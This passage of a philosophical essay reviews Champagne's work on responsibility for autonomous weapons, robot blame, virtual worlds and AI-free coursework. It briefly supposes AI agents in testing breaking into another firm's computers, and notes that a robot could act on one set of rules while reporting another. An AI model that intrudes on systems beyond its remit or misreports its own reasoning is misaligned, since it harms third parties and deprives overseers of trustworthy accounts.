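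Champagne and Tonkens answer the first charge by saying that social practices change, and that people might come to see signing as a real way of taking responsibility. Those who favour blaming robots also appeal to changing practices. The argument is awkward for Champagne and Tonkens, because they reject blaming robots on the grounds that agreeing to treat a robot as guilty doesn't make it guilty. They could say that a human signatory, unlike a robot, will at least feel the punishment, but an innocent scapegoat would feel it too.

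They make a partial concession on causality. They now say that the blank check weakens the causal condition without abandoning it, because switching a robot on counts as a causal connection.

Taddeo and Blanchard's solution is close to the one they criticise. As *A Moral Bind?* (2023) summarises it, an army may use an autonomous weapon only if some person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a moral gambit and insist that it can't simply come with a job. They would allow it only for weapons whose purpose is not to kill, because nobody is entitled to gamble with other people's lives. Champagne and Tonkens designed their argument for killer robots and have no such restriction, but a general who signs for a robot does not thereby obtain the consent of the people it may kill.

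### Is switching it on enough?

The concession about causality changes the theory more than Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge. In the first paper, a person could be responsible for a robot's acts even if her prior agreement was her only link to them, and they called the causal chain "inessential". In 2023 they write that pressing the switch "lays quite a bit of blame at the button-pusher's feet". If pressing the switch already brings that much blame, it is fair to ask what the signature adds.

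Their own examples suggest that we could often do without a signature. They compare people who activate robots to the owner of a pit bull, whom we judge by whether she leashed the dog or recklessly let it loose, even though dog owners don't sign anything. They also condemn anyone who activates a robot and walks away without accepting responsibility. If we can blame that person, who has signed nothing, then blame doesn't require a signature.

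They make a similar mistake when they count two other philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, as supporters of the blank check. In the passage they quote, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that we can hold a properly trained commander culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that unlawfully kills civilians. The passage contains no promise or signature, and the commander is culpable because of her decision. Wood (2024) likewise argues that in almost all cases some human will be obviously responsible for deploying an "autonomous" weapon and for everything that follows.

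But ordinary recklessness makes a person guilty of taking an unreasonable risk, which is usually a lesser offence than murder, while a blank check could expose her to blame for the killing itself. Recklessness also doesn't apply to someone who took a reasonable risk with proper care. Only the signature could justify blaming that person, and Kiener's objection is strongest in this case.

The blank check is more convincing as a rule for institutions. Dozens of people may help to build and finance a robot, and each can blame the others when it hurts someone. A signature settles in advance who has to answer for the harm, and proves that the signer knew about the risk. An institution can adopt this rule without accepting that agreement alone can create blame.

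### Gaps that trouble nobody

Other philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps need filling. Peter Königs accepts that they can occur but thinks we need not worry much about them, because we can still blame manufacturers or operators who were malicious, reckless or negligent, so people will have reason to be careful. Huzeyfe Demirtas compares an AI weapon to an arrow. A soldier who took all reasonable precautions before shooting an arrow is not responsible if it kills the wrong person, and Demirtas doesn't find this troubling.

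In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Champagne argues that Königs's position is contradictory. He says he could shrug at learning that the solar system has eight planets instead of nine, but not at news of another sociopath in his neighbourhood, because anyone who understands what a sociopath is will see that this is bad. He thinks anyone who understands the term "responsibility gap" will likewise see that such a gap is bad, since being able to hold people responsible is good and a gap is the lack of that ability.

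Königs had anticipated this, writing that if a gap is a problem by definition, he would simply say that there are no gaps. Champagne replies that he would count this as "incremental progress", because the position would at least be consistent. But it would not settle the real disagreement, because we would still have to decide whether it is bad, in a particular case, that nobody is to blame for what a machine did. Some philosophers even see advantages in nobody being to blame. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues against treating every gap as something to plug or dissolve, and defining gaps as problems does not refute that argument.

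Champagne has a better reply to Demirtas. An arrow that hits the wrong person has gone astray, but an autonomous robot might work perfectly and still choose to kill the wrong person. He compares such a robot to the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who decide where to go. Few people would want the police to carry such a gun. But an officer who fired one into a crowd would be reckless, as Königs would say.

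Champagne resists this conclusion by insisting on strict autonomy. He argues that if nobody can connect a robot's action to anything its manufacturer did or intended, we have no grounds for calling the manufacturer reckless. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, in which knowing that a robot might do harm was enough to make blame relevant. He might say that manufacturers are in a different position from the people who switch robots on, but a manufacturer who sells such a robot also knows about the danger.

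### A present-day test

Champagne's 2025 chapter opens with the claim that nobody has yet built a robot that can make its own decisions. Suppose, then, that a company is testing existing AI agents and the agents break into another firm's computers. The victim sues the company, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

That would be an allegation of ordinary fault. If the claim is right, people at the company could have foreseen the attack and done more to prevent it, so there is no responsibility gap and no need for a blank check. Even if the company could show that nobody could have predicted what the agents did, the agents still wouldn't be autonomous in Champagne's strict sense. His chapter describes a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times and whose maker can't predict what it will do in a given situation, yet he doesn't think anyone has built a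 machine that decides for itself.

A signed blank check would still make a difference, because it would name a person who had agreed to answer for the agents whether or not anyone foresaw the attack. Without one, the victim has to argue about what the company could have foreseen.

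## Why he separates the real from the artificial in robots, virtual worlds and teaching

In 2021 the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* published an exchange between Champagne and Daniel Tigard, a philosopher at the Technical University of Munich, about whether a machine can be responsible for what it does. Champagne and Tonkens had assumed that we can't fairly blame a robot. Tigard thought that in a limited sense we might, so Champagne had to defend that assumption.

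### Holding responsible and being responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard contrasts two views of responsibility. On the first, it is a property that a person has or lacks, and we blame people correctly when we detect it. On the second, it is a process in which we blame people, ask them to explain themselves and forgive them, and a person is responsible because we treat them in these ways. Tigard doesn't fully commit to either view, but he leans towards the second because it allows our practices to adapt to machines. He notes that we already fine corporations, although a corporation can hardly respond to punishment as a person does. He also thinks that treating some machines as moral subjects may be good for our own moral development.

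Champagne thinks this is backwards. In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, he writes that people become murderers when they kill, whether or not anybody finds out. His other example is a woman in Quebec who worked as a nurse for 20 years, including in the operating room, apparently without a nursing degree. Officials caught her when she enrolled in a training course and her age did not match her licence number. Nobody identified anything she had done badly, yet it seemed to matter a great deal that she was not a real nurse. Champagne infers that people care what something is as well as how it performs.

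The example suits Tigard better. The woman lacked a qualification, which other people grant. The president of Quebec's order of nurses also worried about her performance, saying she "could have committed acts" with serious consequences for patients.

Champagne's other example is stronger. You are on holiday in China when officials arrest you for spying and ask where a secret briefcase is. You say you don't know, which is also what a spy would say. State television reports that you refused to cooperate, and more than a billion people blame you, but their blame can't make you know where the briefcase is. Champagne concludes that "being held responsible is not being responsible". He thinks the same is true of robots, which lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, however well their answers imitate ours.

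This refutes the crude view that enough blame makes anyone guilty, but one can defend the process view without believing that. In his answer, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard draws on P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that holding people responsible consists largely of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. These reactions have rules. We stop resenting someone when we learn that he didn't do it or couldn't have known. A follower of Strawson can therefore say that the billion accusers are breaking the rules of their own practice.

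Some of Tigard's other points are weaker. Champagne wrote that the objective view of responsibility has "been around for too long" to be easily dislodged, and Tigard answers that Strawson's enormous influence shows otherwise. But Strawson influenced philosophers, and Champagne was talking about people in general. To support locating responsibility in our practices, Tigard also cites Champagne's remark that once a jury has found someone guilty, that person "is (and thus was) guilty". But Champagne began that sentence with "assuming a proper method of inquiry", and the word "was" implies that the person was guilty before the verdict.

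Tigard and Champagne disagree less than it seems. Tigard grants that AI systems are not enough like us to bear the kind of responsibility we bear. Champagne agrees that treating some machines as if they were moral subjects might be good for us, within limits. He imagines that the pretence could lead to maximum-security prisons where robot guards watch robot inmates display boredom and remorse.

Much of Champagne's evidence concerns what people will accept. He observes that *Star Trek: The Next Generation* devoted a whole episode to settling the moral standing of Data, an android, while nobody ever raised the question about Worf, an alien. But the judge in that episode rules in Data's favour, which does little to support Champagne's case. His reliance on people's attitudes is also odd, because he is defending the view that attitudes don't settle who is responsible.

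He is more convincing on robots that explain themselves. He cites a 2019 study in *Science Robotics* that found the parts of a system that did most to win people's trust were not necessarily the parts that contributed most to the task. A robot could therefore act on one set of rules and report another. People misreport their motives too, but this possibility is a good reason not to accept a machine's account of itself without checking it.

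### Something to lose

Champagne refuses to blame robots mainly because they have no "skin in the game". To support this, he cites a theory of value he published as a doctoral student, in *Axiomatizing umwelt normativity* (2011). "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular kind of creature senses it and acts in it. A flower stem is a path to an ant, a pipe full of liquid to a spittlebug and a mouthful to a cow. Semioticians had added that animals sort things into those to approach, avoid or ignore. Champagne wanted to know why anything should be good or bad for a creature in the first place.

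He took his answer from the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand, who held that things can matter only to a being that can die. She imagined an immortal robot that moves and acts but cannot be damaged. It would have nothing to gain or lose, and so no reason to prefer one thing to another.

Champagne turned this into a small formal system. We always judge an object, P, against some standard, S. P is a value if its presence implies the presence of S (written P ⊃ S) or its absence implies the absence of S. It is a disvalue if its presence implies the absence of S or its absence implies the presence of S. The symbol ⊃ can't have its usual logical meaning here, because then anything that exists alongside a living animal would be both good and bad for that animal. Champagne says he is not using the symbols in the ordinary way, and he presumably means that P helps bring S about.

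Anything we value can serve as the standard for something else. An engine is good for a car, and the car may be good for getting to work. Champagne argues that such a chain is only a series of causes and effects unless it ends in some creature's own life. He thinks the creature has to want to go on living, and he doesn't think anyone can prove that it ought to.

The theory gives less support to his view of robots than he suggests. He says in a footnote that Rand's robot has no values because it is immortal, not because it is a robot. Real robots rust and break, so this reason does not apply to them. He also applies the theory to plants. Drought is bad for a tree even if the tree feels nothing, but people don't punish trees. Having something to lose is therefore not enough to make punishment possible, so Champagne also needs Sparrow's premise that only a being that can suffer can be punished.

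### Can agreement make someone responsible?

The reply to Tigard seems to conflict with the blank check, in which a person becomes responsible for a robot by agreeing to take responsibility. Champagne anticipates this problem and writes that although he and Tonkens separated causing harm from answering for it, they still require that a human suffer in the end.

Suffering alone doesn't remove the conflict, since the traveller can suffer too. Consent does more to remove it, because the traveller signed nothing. Once you have made a promise, it is a fact that you made it, and anyone who later denies it is mistaken. A signature could work the same way, making the signer answerable for the robot whatever the crowd believed. Champagne can hold both positions if he allows that some facts about responsibility exist only because people created them.

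But suppose the traveller had freely agreed, before the trip, to take the punishment if a friend turned out to be a spy. He has consented and he can suffer, but he still isn't a spy, so his agreement may make him liable to a penalty without making him guilty. Champagne mentions in the same reply that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished liability from the capacity to answer for one's actions. Champagne could use that distinction to say that signing creates liability and that robots lack the capacity. This would make his position consistent, but it would also concede much of Kiener's point that a signature can't make someone deserve blame.

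### Do robots feel nothing?

In the introduction to his 2018 book, Champagne treats quality and function as features that are "always bound together" and that we separate only in thought. If so, we might expect a robot that did everything we do to feel what we feel. In 2021, however, he cites the book and writes that qualia are "by definition, epiphenomenal", meaning they contribute nothing to what the mind does.

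In the book, however, Champagne writes that a full account of the mind should cover "both qualia and their practical effects". Perhaps he meant in 2021 only that we ignore a quality's effects when we consider it by itself. That would make the two works consistent, but his remark would then be about how we think of feelings, and we couldn't use it to decide whether a robot has any.

A footnote in his 2021 reply contains a better solution. He insists that no robotic duplicate could match us in every conceivable effect, as Peirce's practical test would require. An unfeeling robot would then do something differently from us, even if nobody had noticed it yet. Quality and function need not be separated, because the robot would lack some of our functions as well as our feelings.

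He doesn't say which functions those are. A functionalist could look for them, and if engineers later built them into a robot, Champagne would have little ground for denying that it felt anything. His more modest claim, that imitating human behaviour doesn't prove a machine has a mind, fits the book well. But he also says outright that robots do not suffer, which he cannot show with his theory of signs.

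### Virtual worlds

Champagne makes a similar distinction in *The Virtual isn't Real* (2024), a reply to Chalmers. In a 2017 article and the book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argued that the objects in virtual reality are real and that life there could be as good as life outside it. He added that we can't rule out that we already live in a simulation. Champagne grants that a simulation might fool everyone at a given moment, but argues that it would still differ from reality in five ways.

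The first concerns cause and effect. A programmer has to write the laws of a virtual world and could rewrite them. Champagne imagines a film set whose designer switches a lamp on and off to match every sunrise and sunset of the year. An observer could find a law in the pattern, but it would hold only because the designer kept to a schedule. When one video-game character hits another, neither affects the other, because the computer produces both images.

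A simulation also has a different past and future from the real world. Somebody had to build the simulation, so the real world is older, and the simulation will eventually break down, as all machines do. Champagne calls this "malfunctionism". He follows Peirce in thinking that a fake is something inquiry would expose in the long run, even if nobody alive today sees it happen.

A character in *The Matrix* agrees to return to the simulation for a juicy steak, but something outside the simulation has to feed his body. As Champagne remarks, "he gets the qualia but no calories". Finally, a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger. A zoo visitor who can't tell them apart is still looking at one or the other, just as a dart thrown in the dark has either hit the bull's eye or missed.

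Several of these differences show that something is artificial, not that it is unreal. A bridge has a designer, is younger than the river it crosses and will eventually fall down, but it is a real bridge. Chalmers could agree that a virtual tiger is not an animal and still call it a real digital object, made of data that affect other data. Champagne answers that Gollum doesn't become real just because *The Lord of the Rings* keeps playing in an empty cinema. But one frame of a film has no effect on the next, whereas the state of a running program helps determine what the program does next.

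The argument from food is the most original of the five, and it works against anyone who hopes to move into virtual reality and leave the body behind. It doesn't rule out that our bodies are simulated too, because simulated bodies could live on simulated food. The computer running the simulation would still need electricity.

Champagne ends by using Chalmers's argument about zombies against him. Chalmers holds that a zombie could be indistinguishable from a conscious person without being conscious, so he should accept that a simulated object could be indistinguishable from a real one without being real. The parallel is loose, because Champagne expects people to eventually detect any simulation, whereas no one could ever tell a zombie from a conscious person.

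### Too many signs

In *Needle in a Needle Stack* (2025), Champagne accepts that AI may produce text and images that nobody can tell from human work, and argues that their sheer number does harm. His argument no longer depends on anyone finding out which things are fake.

Champagne argues that scarcity may be one of the properties you value in something. He is replying to the argument that, because we should treat like things alike, you should value an AI product that has the same properties as something you already value. AI can make an unlimited number of things of that kind, which would destroy the scarcity and with it part of what you cared about. If you find two diamonds you are richer than if you find one, but if diamonds outnumbered gravel, every diamond owner would be poorer. He refers here to his 2011 axioms, because a technology whose presence removes what you value is a disvalue.

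In another of his examples, which concerns trust, a city has a dozen pizzerias, each with a sign that says "Pizzeria". If 36 businesses display the sign but only a dozen are pizzerias, people have good reason to stop believing it. Publishers already have a similar problem. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) recounts that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking new submissions in 2023 because AI had generated so many that the editors couldn't keep up. They had no quick way to find the good stories.

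This supports the argument about trust better than the argument about scarcity. People buy diamonds partly because they are rare, but music lovers don't usually wish there were fewer good songs. Champagne concedes that scarcity doesn't always matter. He wouldn't mind any number of AI diagnostic tools if they helped to cure people, and he would be delighted if those he cares about also became parents. He suggests that scarcity may be vital for operas and PhD dissertations, but offers no general way to tell when it matters.

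His evidence that abundance makes people unhappy is also thin. The two studies he cites, from 2016 and 2020, are about depression among young people and their use of social media and other technology, and both appeared before ChatGPT. He then argues that because you shouldn't destroy what you value, you shouldn't value AI products. This last step is doubtful, since one listener who enjoys an AI-made song destroys nothing. The abundance comes from companies and millions of users, so the argument better supports limiting production than changing anyone's taste.

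### Courses without AI

Grades are signs too, and a good grade is weak evidence of a student's ability if a chatbot could have earned it. About three quarters of Canadian students rely on generative AI for their coursework, according to the Canadian policy magazine Policy Options (2026). Champagne's site, Certified AI-Free Skills and Knowledge, is meant for courses that avoid this problem. As he describes the rule on PhilPeople, all graded work must be done in person and offline, either on paper or orally, which excludes even a take-home essay worth a few marks.

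Other educators think this is the wrong response. Jennifer Figner, provost of the British Columbia Institute of Technology, told CBC that the return to in-person exams was "fear-based". She wants teachers to work out how to include AI in assessment instead of going back to pencil and paper as in 1970. But she also said cheating had become so easy that students who didn't cheat could be at a disadvantage, which is a good argument for at least some exams of the kind Champagne wants.

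One drawback of the rule is that nobody can write a long research paper or a large computer program by hand in an exam room, so a course that teaches these skills must grade something else or go without the certificate. The rule also doesn't cover ungraded work, and students may still use AI to prepare. The certificate shows what they can do unaided in the exam, which is probably enough for an employer who wants to know whether the skill is their own.
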